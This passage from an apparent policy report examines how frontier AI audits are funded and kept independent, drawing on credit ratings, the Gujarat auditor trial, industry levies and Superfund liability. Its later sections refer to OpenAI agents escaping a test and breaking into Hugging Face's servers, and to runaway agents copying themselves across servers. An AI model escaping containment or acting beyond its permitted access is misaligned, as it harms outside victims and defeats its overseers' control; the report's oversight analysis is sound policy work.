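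Of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire has the most complicated interests. It is venture-backed, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, one of OpenAI's main rivals owns part of a company that assesses OpenAI. The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. None of this means Goodfire's engineering is bad. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work, which seems a fairer description than "audit".

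Since the summer, OpenAI has nevertheless given up some control over what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it cannot request the removal of a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

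*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating serious concerns. A six-week engagement falls well short of this standard, although as a pilot it may lead to something longer. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

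### The White House accord and the bills

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Anthropic summarises its pledge as a promise to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An evaluator might test one model for one danger, while an auditor might examine the whole company. The pledge seems to let each signatory choose between them, and Anthropic's summary gives no rule about fees or publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. If OpenAI is right, a signatory can meet the commitment with assessments whose scope it has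 negotiated.

A statute could set firmer terms, but legislators can require an audit and still let the developer choose the auditor and negotiate the price. The first thing to check in any audit bill, including Illinois SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act, is whether the developer keeps those powers. The second is whether the auditor's full report goes to anyone else.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The state would have vetted the certifiers, but a developer could still have chosen the most lenient one. It would have had a strong reason to do so, because the legal defence could have saved it far more than the certifier's fee.

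AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would make it easier to identify and exclude bad auditors, but it would not stop a good auditor from worrying about losing a client.

### Why the client's money can bias the result

An auditor that finds something embarrassing has to weigh two risks. If it reports the finding, it may lose future business. Let V be the value of that business and d the amount by which a harsh report lowers the chance of getting it. If the auditor softens the finding, someone may expose the report as wrong. Let q be the probability of exposure and L the loss to the auditor when it happens. Softening the report pays if

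d · V > q · L.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor's future work is worth $4 million and that a harsh but honest report cuts the chance of getting it from 100% to 50%. Honesty then costs the auditor $2 million on average. If softening the report carries a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million, softening costs $1 million on average, so a purely self-interested auditor would soften the report.

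Few auditors make this calculation deliberately. Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards a client can be unconscious, and many judgements in an AI evaluation leave room for it, such as whether a strange transcript shows deception or confusion. V can also take forms other than money. For METR it could include access to the next model, and for an individual evaluator it could be a job offer.

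Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, are the best-known example of reviewers paid by the companies they review. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise came in bonds where S&P could expect higher fees or where the borrower was weaker.

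By the 2000s banks were turning mortgages into complex securities and could shop among the rating agencies for the best grade. Investors lost heavily. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees don't explain all of those downgrades, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An agency with no conflict of interest might have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to keep making it as the warning signs accumulated.

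### The trial in Gujarat

Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial, which the researchers ran with the regulator. Of the 473 plants in the trial, 233 were chosen at random for a new system and 240 stayed under the old one.

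The new system changed four things together. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technicians then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

The technicians also took readings at plants under the old system and found that 59% broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The auditors of those plants had reported that 7% did, and a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

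Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' emissions varied). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

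In the inequality above, random assignment and the fixed fee brought d close to zero, because auditors no longer lost the client if they filed a harsh report. The second measurements raised q, and accuracy pay directly rewarded auditors for being right. The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and a legislature that copied only the fixed fee might not get the same result.

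The Gujarat trial strongly supports the general claim that auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit can report falsely on a huge scale, and that changing their incentives can correct this quickly. AI developers and their evaluators should not expect to be exempt. But the size of the effect in Gujarat can't be applied to AI evaluation, because the old system there was corrupt in a way that nobody has shown AI evaluation to be. METR, which takes no fee, does not fit the old system at all.

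A bigger difference is that AI safety is harder to measure. A technician can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed threshold at which a model is too deceptive or a sandbox too weak. Two competent teams can also get different results from the same model because they prompt it differently. Brundage and colleagues add that developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for anyone to verify. If a second team disagrees with the first, the cause might be bias, a poor method or a bad question.

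Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to reassign among them. There are perhaps half a dozen leading US AI developers, and specialised evaluators together have only a few hundred full-time staff. The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could punish polluters. If nobody has the power to act on an AI audit, a more honest report may change the developer's behaviour much less.

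### Loosening the developer's grip

Having a third party assign the auditor would be the most direct remedy. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar arrangement, Senator Al Franken's proposal for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act sent the idea to the Securities and Exchange Commission for study, and the commission has not adopted it. For AI, random assignment from the whole list of auditors would work badly, because an expert on biological weapons cannot replace an expert on sandbox security. An administrator could instead choose at random among the teams qualified for a particular question, if there are at least two.

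A fixed fee stops the developer from rewarding leniency or driving the price so low that the auditor skips work. But AI audits vary so much that a single fee would be too low for the difficult ones. A schedule with separate rates for staff time and computing would handle this variation better. The administrator could collect the money from the developer under audit or from a fund that all developers pay into.

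Re-checks are probably easier to introduce than assignment. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, with the same access. If costs were proportional, repeating a fifth of an evaluation that used $400,000 of computing would add about $80,000. The developer would have to keep that version and the logs, because otherwise different results could be due to a change in the system. Re-checks cover only what the first team tested, so someone would also need to review what it left out.

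Accounting rules offer a model for limiting an auditor's revenue from one client. In the European Union, if a listed company pays more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm must tell the company's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. A specialised AI auditor would find a strict 15% cap hard to meet. If the six signatories of the White House accord were its only clients and paid equal fees, each would supply 16.7% of its income. To stay under the cap, the auditor would need at least seven equal clients or other income, such as donations or government contracts.

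Mandatory rotation reduces an auditor's incentive to please a client in the hope of repeat business. The EU generally requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, and the US requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five. AI changes quickly, so an AI rule would need a shorter term than ten years. But evaluators take months to learn a developer's internal systems, and a new team would be easier to mislead. Replacing the lead evaluator while keeping some of the team would preserve more knowledge, although the evaluators' organisation would still have a reason to please the developer.

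None of this stops an evaluator from hoping for a job at the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms so that developers cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Adding questions about recent jobs, past consulting and current job talks could close the AEF-1 gaps that Bak-Coleman identifies. In a field this small, a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people best able to do the work, so audits may at first have to rely more on disclosure and recusal from particular judgements.

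The public also needs to know what redactions conceal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a shortened or redacted report and give the full one to the developer's board and, in some cases, to regulators. An outsider with the full report could then judge whether the redactions protect trade secrets or hide embarrassing evidence.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend who should pay for audits. They list insurers, regulators, business customers and industry-wide levies as possible sources of funding and call for research, because there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work. They consider insurers promising, but an insurer may care only about losses its policy covers, and a false claim that a sandbox never leaks would cost it nothing.

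Better incentives also cannot make an audit reveal more than its methods allow. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance and recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. At that level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the authors think the top two levels are not yet feasible. A developer that lies to the public may also lie to its auditor, and at present even a well-paid, independent auditor could miss the deception.

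### When a public body should do the testing

For the most sensitive tests, a government could leave out private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine US systems for auditing risky products and infrastructure, including aircraft, medical software, radio devices and the cyber security of nuclear plants. Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive and expensive to check, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public officials help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under the supervision of a public body.

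Advanced AI scores high on all four conditions, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Such tests might reveal how to remove a model's safeguards, or enough about its design to help a competitor or a foreign government. Private firms could do much of the rest under public supervision, including audits of governance and security, and tests in which the auditor only asks a model questions and studies its answers.

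The case studies describe who does the auditing but don't measure how well they do it. Aviation regulators are heavily involved, perhaps because their involvement works or because crashes frightened legislators into demanding it. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their argument depends on the assumption that oversight works best when the auditor's characteristics match the nature of the risk. That is plausible for AI, but the nine cases don't prove it.

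Stein and colleagues roughly estimate, as a first attempt, that public testing might need hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU. The UK AI Security Institute, the nearest existing example, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart has far less. Developers can pay these experts much more than governments can, so a public body can end up with the same shortage of skills as a private auditor, and the same worry about staff who hope to work for the companies they test.

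Public money does not guarantee access either. A government institute that can test a model only with the developer's consent has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, just as METR does. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators guarantee access for public bodies, and that governments fund the testing with a mix of public money and industry fees.

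## Fees and pooled funds paid by the whole industry

If every developer pays into a common fund and someone other than the developers hires the auditors, no auditor's income depends on the developer it examines. Regulators of accounting, medicines and social media already get much of their money from industry levies, and New York will start charging large AI developers in 2027. These levies pay for supervisors rather than private auditors, so they are more useful as models for collecting the money than for deciding how to spend it.

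### Two designs for a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a voluntary fund. Leading AI companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, then roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, would recruit the founding members and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

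Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents computing from a cloud provider has mostly running costs, so it would pay much less than one that builds its own data centres. A bigger weakness is that a developer expecting an embarrassing audit could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues give a similar warning about Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but the board depends on Meta's goodwill for anything more.

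Kalkar and colleagues want a statute that makes developers pay. Recent state laws do not go that far. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organizations to assess AI systems against set criteria. It does not require any developer to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. A pooled fund would be a natural way to meet that condition.

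### How the money would reach an auditor

In Kalkar and colleagues' design, an oversight body decides which evaluators qualify as IVOs. A fund administrator operates under that body but has its own governors, who cannot include developers or IVOs. The administrator collects and holds the fees, and selects and pays the IVOs. A publicly accountable body approves its budget, and outside accountants check its books every year.

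Developers would pay in advance. The fee would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as how many model families a developer has, how much they change and how complex they are to assess. Smaller firms would pay on a sliding scale. Only frontier developers would pay at first, and companies that build AI into their own products and services would join later.

The administrator divides the money among five accounts:

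- core verification, which pays for the ordinary evaluations;
- a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting systems after a fix;
- grants for new test methods, training and new evaluators;
- public reporting of combined results;
- administration, including security, appeals and financial audits.

The paper does not propose how much money should go to routine evaluations and how much to the reserve. An administrator under pressure to finish the evaluations would be tempted to spend the reserve on them, so a statute could set a minimum reserve balance.

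Suppose the administrator needs someone to test a developer's claim that its sandbox blocks all internet access. IVOs bid by submitting plans that specify the system version, the methods and the evidence they will need. An allocation committee first rejects any bidder without the necessary expertise or security, then compares prices. If several bidders qualify, the committee rotates the work or picks the best bid. Committee members serve fixed terms and step aside if they have a conflict of interest. The developer can object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.

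The IVO receives its money in stages, for example when it finishes collecting data, when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits its final assessment. It must use certified evaluators and either follow its plan or justify any changes to it. It earns no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, and the administrator does not see the findings. Unlike the later stage of the Gujarat trial, the scheme pays no bonus for accuracy. However, the oversight body reviews the quality of each IVO's work, and the committee considers those reviews when it assigns the next job.

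When an IVO is paid in stages, a developer that withholds its logs can keep it from finishing data collection. The IVO may then not get paid, so it has a reason to accept whatever data the developer offers. Kalkar and colleagues allow an IVO to conclude that it had insufficient evidence. The contract should also treat a documented refusal as the end of data collection, so that the IVO gets paid and reports the refusal.

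Nobody has tried this design, and several of the bodies it needs do not exist. Some of the people who wrote the paper also work for organisations that evaluate AI, which could gain from such a fund. The design's main elements have precedents, though, and the established levies provide a better test of its fees.

### Three levies already in use

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the firms that audit US listed companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it charges an "accounting support fee" to listed companies and to brokers and dealers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must approve both the board's budget and the fee, which cannot exceed the board's recoverable expenses (SEC, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026). The fee for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which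 listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest (Ho, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). Listed companies pay in proportion to their market value.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply for approval of a drug and an annual "program fee" for each approved product. Application fees bring in a fifth of the target revenue, and program fees bring in the rest. The FDA sets the application fee using a ten-year average of the number of fee-paying applications, so one unusual year doesn't cause a large jump (Lachman Consultants, *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027*, 2026).

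RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives the fee for an application with clinical data as $4,600,753 and the program fee as $416,857 per approved product. A company that files one such application and has three approved products will pay about $5.85 million. The application fee is the same whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, and the European Commission supervises the largest ones, those with at least 45 million users in the EU. It charges them for the work. The European Commission starts by dividing its estimated annual costs by the number of services it supervises, and then adjusts each service's amount for its number of users. In rules it drafted for the fee, the European Commission (2023) noted that no provider may pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. (Some press reports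 give 0.05% as the rate of the fee, but it is the ceiling.)

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the costs covered by the fee at €42.56 million in 2025. With 24 services under supervision at the end of that year, an equal split would have been about €1.8 million per service before any adjustment for user numbers.

| Levy | Who pays | How the payers divide it | Recent size |
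|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB support fee | Listed companies, brokers and dealers | By market value, for listed companies | $306.0m in 2026 |
| PDUFA fees | Drug companies | Per application and per approved product | $1.52bn base revenue for 2027, before adjustments |
| DSA supervisory fee | The largest platforms and search engines | By users, up to 0.05% of net income | €42.6m of costs in 2025 |

None of these formulas includes fault. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, on the social network X, but the supervisory fee still depends on users and income. Similarly, a listed company that publishes false accounts pays the same support fee as an honest company of the same value.

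PDUFA is the most useful precedent for AI. A developer could pay one fee for each new frontier model and an annual fee for each model in use, which would give the fund steady income and extra money when there was more to test. The DSA's income ceiling would suit AI badly, because a loss-making developer would pay nothing even if its models were the most dangerous in the industry. The other developers would then have to cover its share, or the supervisor would run short of money.

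### The European fee in court

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees under the EU's Digital Services Act, arguing that the Commission's method produced disproportionate charges (InnovationAus, *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*). The Commission had estimated each platform's users with a common method that relied on figures from two data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb (EU General Court, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025).

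On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the fee decisions the Commission had sent to individual companies, because the Commission had set out the method in an attachment to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the judgments, explains that such an essential part of the fee belonged in a delegated act, a general rule to which the European Parliament and the member states can object before it takes effect.

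The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, while the Commission corrected the method. The money at stake for each company was modest. *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (Brussels Signal, 2025) reports that Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024. But *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) found that disputes over the fees and how users are counted were still going on in August 2026.

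An AI levy could run into similar trouble. If it charged by number of users, lawyers could argue over whether a person who uses a model through another company's app counts, and for which developer. Revenue is easier to check, although a company such as Google would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest. The legislature should set the measure in the statute or say clearly who decides it and by what procedure.

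### New York's charge on large developers

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. It requires the department to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

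A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. If it pays late, the office can, after a hearing, charge it an additional amount equal to its assessment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that California's SB 53 requires no such filing.

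"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act does not specify in proportion to what. The department could use revenue, computing, the number of models or equal shares. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can make rules to implement the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Publishing the formula as a rule before sending any bills would help avoid the European Commission's mistake.

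The charge pays for the office's work, such as reading risk summaries and reviewing incident reports. The act does not set up a fund for external audits. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can seek those penalties, and must do so in court. The pro rata clause does not let the department charge a developer a larger share because its safety claim was false.

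### Sharing out $100 million

A surcharge for fault would fill that gap. Suppose a statute creates a $100 million audit fund, including a $20 million reserve, and charges five developers according to their revenue. If a developer's revenue is r and the five have a combined revenue of R, it pays

$100 million × r / R.

During the year, an audit shows that Developer D falsely claimed to monitor all its tests. The fund spends $15 million from its reserve on the investigation and on retesting D's models, and then has to replace that money. The table compares two ways to replace it, using invented revenues.

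| Developer | Revenue | Annual fee | Fee if all five refill the reserve | Fee if D refills the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40bn | $40m | $46m | $40m |
| B | $30bn | $30m | $34.5m | $30m |
| C | $20bn | $20m | $23m | $20m |
| D | $8bn | $8m | $9.2m | $23m |
| E | $2bn | $2m | $2.3m | $2m |
| Total | $100bn | $100m | $115m | $115m |

When all five developers refill the reserve, D pays only $1.2 million of the $15 million because it is small, and its rivals pay the other $13.8 million. Under the same rule, A would bear 40% of the cost of its own false claim and E only 2%, so the smallest developer would have the least reason to be careful. The surcharge makes each developer bear the whole cost of its own false claim.

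A simpler rule would double the weight of D's revenue in the formula. D's fee would rise from $8 million to about $14.8 million, but the others would pay less and the fund would still collect only $100 million, leaving the $15 million shortfall. The size of the increase would also have little to do with the damage. If A had made the false claim and the investigation had cost the same, doubling A's weight would have added $17.1 million to its fee, compared with $6.8 million for D. A surcharge equal to the documented cost is fairer and easier to defend on appeal.

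It is still only repayment, so deterrence requires a separate penalty, as the earlier example of a $50 million saving showed.

### Do honest developers still subsidise dishonest ones?

The main objection to pooled funds is that careful firms pay for careless ones. The surcharge answers much of this objection, but D may contest the finding for years while the reserve is nearly empty. The fund would probably have to collect the $15 million from all five firms first, then credit A, B, C and E once D paid. Those four would in effect be lending D money, so D should also owe interest.

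The other developers would sometimes never receive the credit. If the fund can prove a false claim only half the time, D's expected share of the $15 million falls from the full amount to $8.1 million, and the others' rises to $6.9 million. They would also have to pay if D went bankrupt. A statute could limit how much they contribute in a year, but someone, most likely taxpayers, would have to cover the rest.

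D's rivals also gain if D loses its case. In the table, a finding against D saves A $6 million. That is a good reason to keep developers off any panel that decides fault. Kalkar and colleagues already exclude developers from governing the fund.

Routine fees can contain a less obvious subsidy. A pays $40 million because it has the most revenue, but auditing it might cost only $25 million, while E pays $2 million and might need $10 million of work. Charging by workload, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would bring fees closer to costs, but it would also give developers a reason to describe major updates as minor, and it could burden a small firm whose model is unusually complicated. Some cross-subsidy seems reasonable in exchange for a fee that is simple to calculate and hard to manipulate, provided that the fee excludes the cost of false claims.

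An honest developer also benefits from paying industry-wide fees, because customers and regulators have more reason to trust a favourable report when the developer did not choose the auditor or negotiate the audit fee.

### Pressure on the fund

Pooling removes one kind of dependence and creates others. The PCAOB has thousands of payers, and most of its fee comes from companies other than the audit firms it inspects. An AI fund would have a handful of payers and would examine those same companies. In the example, A supplies 40% of the money, so if it could delay its payment without much consequence, it could influence the administrator without a seat on any committee. New York's rule that a developer must pay before it can operate is a good protection against this.

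The government can also press for cuts to an oversight body that industry funds. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins as saying that the PCAOB's support fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". The board's 2026 budget is 9.4% smaller than the previous year's, and Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* attributes the cuts to pressure from the SEC. Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* reports that the fee fell from $374.9 million to $306 million and that the board planned to reduce its staff by 47, to 817.

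The cuts may have removed waste, and some public body should be able to limit a levy's growth. But an administration that disliked AI audits could cut their funding in the same way. Automatic federal spending limits also apply to the PCAOB, which had to hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget, according to the SEC's order, even though the money does not come from taxpayers. The statute for an AI fund could exempt it from such limits and guarantee a minimum for the reserve.

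Under PDUFA, the FDA collects fees from drug companies promptly. The agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists program fee invoices for 2027 as due on 1 October 2026, the first day of the financial year. But the FDA's authority to charge the fees lasts only until September 2027. Congress has to renew it every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with drug companies over its performance goals, including how quickly it will review applications. AI developers would welcome a similar chance to bargain over speed and access. A permanent levy with an annual public review of the budget would give them less leverage.

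It is harder to make the evaluators independent of developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing social ties and similar views about AI risk among evaluators and developers' staff, which could produce a "monoculture". Evaluators hired only from this group could be financially independent and still overlook the same problems as the developers. The account for training and new evaluators is meant to widen the choice, but that will take years. Until then, the fund would be the main customer for a small group of firms, and an IVO might be reluctant to criticise the administrator that assigns its work.

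### When the reserve is too small

A single large investigation could empty the $20 million reserve in the example. Repeating OpenAI's search through its logs after the Hugging Face attack would cost an outsider about $13 million to $50 million in computing, by the earlier estimate. At the top of that range, the reserve would run out with $30 million still to pay. An emergency levy could raise the rest, but it would add 30% to every developer's fee for the year.

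The fund could save much of that money by requiring the developer under investigation to provide the computing, with the IVO controlling what runs on it. The reserve would then mostly pay for people, some of whom it would need to retain in advance because experts take time to recruit. The European Commission recruited 80 people for its DSA work in 2025, but later than planned, so it had less staff time than forecast.

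Containment and repair could cost far more. The RAISE Act's definition of a catastrophe includes disasters that cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One billion dollars is 50 times the reserve in the example and ten times the whole fund. If the five developers tried to raise $1 billion through the levy in one year, on top of their ordinary fees, E's bill would rise from $2 million to $22 million, even if E had never had an incident. An audit fund should pay for the investigation, urgent expert help and retesting, and a separate source should cover repairs and victims' losses.

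## Paying for containment: cost recovery, bonds and insurance

Containment is more urgent than an audit, which can still establish what happened if it starts a month late. An agent loose in another company's servers can do more damage every hour, so the victim or a public body usually has to act and pay first, as Hugging Face did. The cost depends on how far the agent got.

The victim or public body can recover that money only if it has a legal claim against the developer and the developer has enough left to pay it. American environmental law has dealt with both problems for decades.

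### How Superfund makes polluters pay

The U.S. *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980*, known as Superfund, makes the owner and operator of a toxic waste site liable for cleaning it up. It also makes liable whoever ran the site when the waste arrived, the companies that sent waste there and some of the firms that transported it. The government does not have to prove that any of them was careless. A company avoids liability only if it shows that the sole cause of the contamination was an act of God, an act of war or an unconnected third party. If it blames a third party, it must also show that it took due care itself.

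The D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2010) sets out the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) four options for cleaning up a contaminated site. EPA can negotiate a settlement with the companies responsible, or clean up the site with money from a public fund and sue them for the cost. It can also ask a federal court to order them to do the work, or issue the order itself if it finds that there may be an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. According to EPA's *Superfund Unilateral Orders*, the agency issues such orders when companies will not settle or refuse work they had agreed to do.

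A company that receives an order can't challenge it in court straight away. It can do the work, ask EPA for its money back and sue if EPA refuses, arguing that it wasn't liable or that EPA chose an arbitrary remedy. Or it can refuse and wait for EPA either to sue or to do the work and claim the cost. If a court then finds that the company wilfully disobeyed a proper order without "sufficient cause", it can fine the company for each day it disobeyed. In 2010 the fine was $37,500 a day and could build up for up to six years, to a total of about $82 million.

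If a company defies a cleanup order and EPA has to do the work, the court can also award punitive damages of up to three times the cost. The statute adds these to the cost itself, so a $40 million cleanup could cost the company $160 million, although EPA describes the maximum as three times what it spent.

General Electric, which had received at least 68 of these orders, argued that such large penalties made the right to refuse worthless. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because a judge decides afresh whether the company was liable and can excuse it if it had good reason to refuse. But Hyatt (2016), writing for the American College of Environmental Lawyers, points out that the statute does not define "sufficient cause" and that courts have rarely interpreted it, so refusing is risky. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that EPA routinely issues these orders when there is no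 emergency, without first giving the company a hearing before a neutral decision-maker.

Under Superfund, private parties who pay necessary response costs can also claim them, with interest, from those responsible. The work must have followed the national contingency plan, the federal rules for such cleanups.

### What an AI version would need

An AI law could let an agency order the developer to contain a dangerous system, or contain the system itself and then bill the developer. The agency should need evidence of danger to use either power, but a false safety claim could affect how much the developer owes. Superfund caps some of a polluter's liability for damages, but lifts the cap for wilful misconduct, for safety violations that were the main cause of the pollution, and for refusing to cooperate with officials. An AI law could lift a similar cap for a developer that had made a false safety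 claim.

The law would also have to define which costs a victim can recover. Isolating machines, replacing stolen credentials, warning users and hiring forensic experts are obvious candidates, but security that the victim should have had anyway is not. Most of the $100 million in computing that Hugging Face requested for new defences would probably not qualify. If the agency published rules in advance, a victim would know during the emergency what it could claim later.

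Toxic waste mostly stays near the site, whereas a runaway agent could copy itself to servers in another country. An order to the developer would achieve little if the developer had lost control. The agency would therefore need the power to direct cloud providers and other bystanders, and a fund to repay them. It would also need to limit the liability of people who help. Under Superfund, someone who assists under the official plan is liable only for negligence, and a state or local government only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Without similar protection, a security firm might hesitate to shut down a server that could also be running another company's payroll.

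Penalties would have to be much larger than Superfund's fine of $37,500 a day, which would not deter a company that spends billions on computing. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt the public it is meant to protect if the gain in safety is worth less than the increase in what people pay to insure themselves against injury.

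Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets the state contain a dangerous system at the developer's expense, and no other AI law enacted in the United States appears to do so.

### What a hacked company can claim now

For now, a victim has to rely on older laws. Contract is the simplest route for a developer's customers, who can negotiate in advance who pays if an agent damages their systems. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that outsiders can't do this because they have no agreement with the developer. An online platform might argue that when an agent opened an account, it bound its developer to the platform's terms of use. The developer would reply that none of its employees had agreed to those terms.

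Most lawsuits against AI companies would probably rest on negligence, according to legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each escape that becomes public makes the next one easier to foresee. But many American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could include overtime, consultants' fees and lost sales. A hacked company would probably have to argue that the agents had also damaged its property, such as its data.

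*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes a new California law that generally stops defendants, including AI developers, from avoiding liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of its case.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) suits a hacked company's losses better. It is mainly a criminal law against hacking, but victims can also sue under it. According to Alston & Bird, they may recover losses including investigation and repair costs and lost business. The obstacle is intent, because the act covers people who intentionally get into a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI had told its agents to attack test software, not Hugging Face.

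Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a possible answer in a clause about recklessness. They argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to outside networks could be reckless. But the clause they quote covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. It appears to require that the break-in itself be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless.

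The Morris worm case leaves the same gap. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But he had written the program to get into other people's computers, and a developer whose agents escaped from a test could say that it had meant to keep them out.

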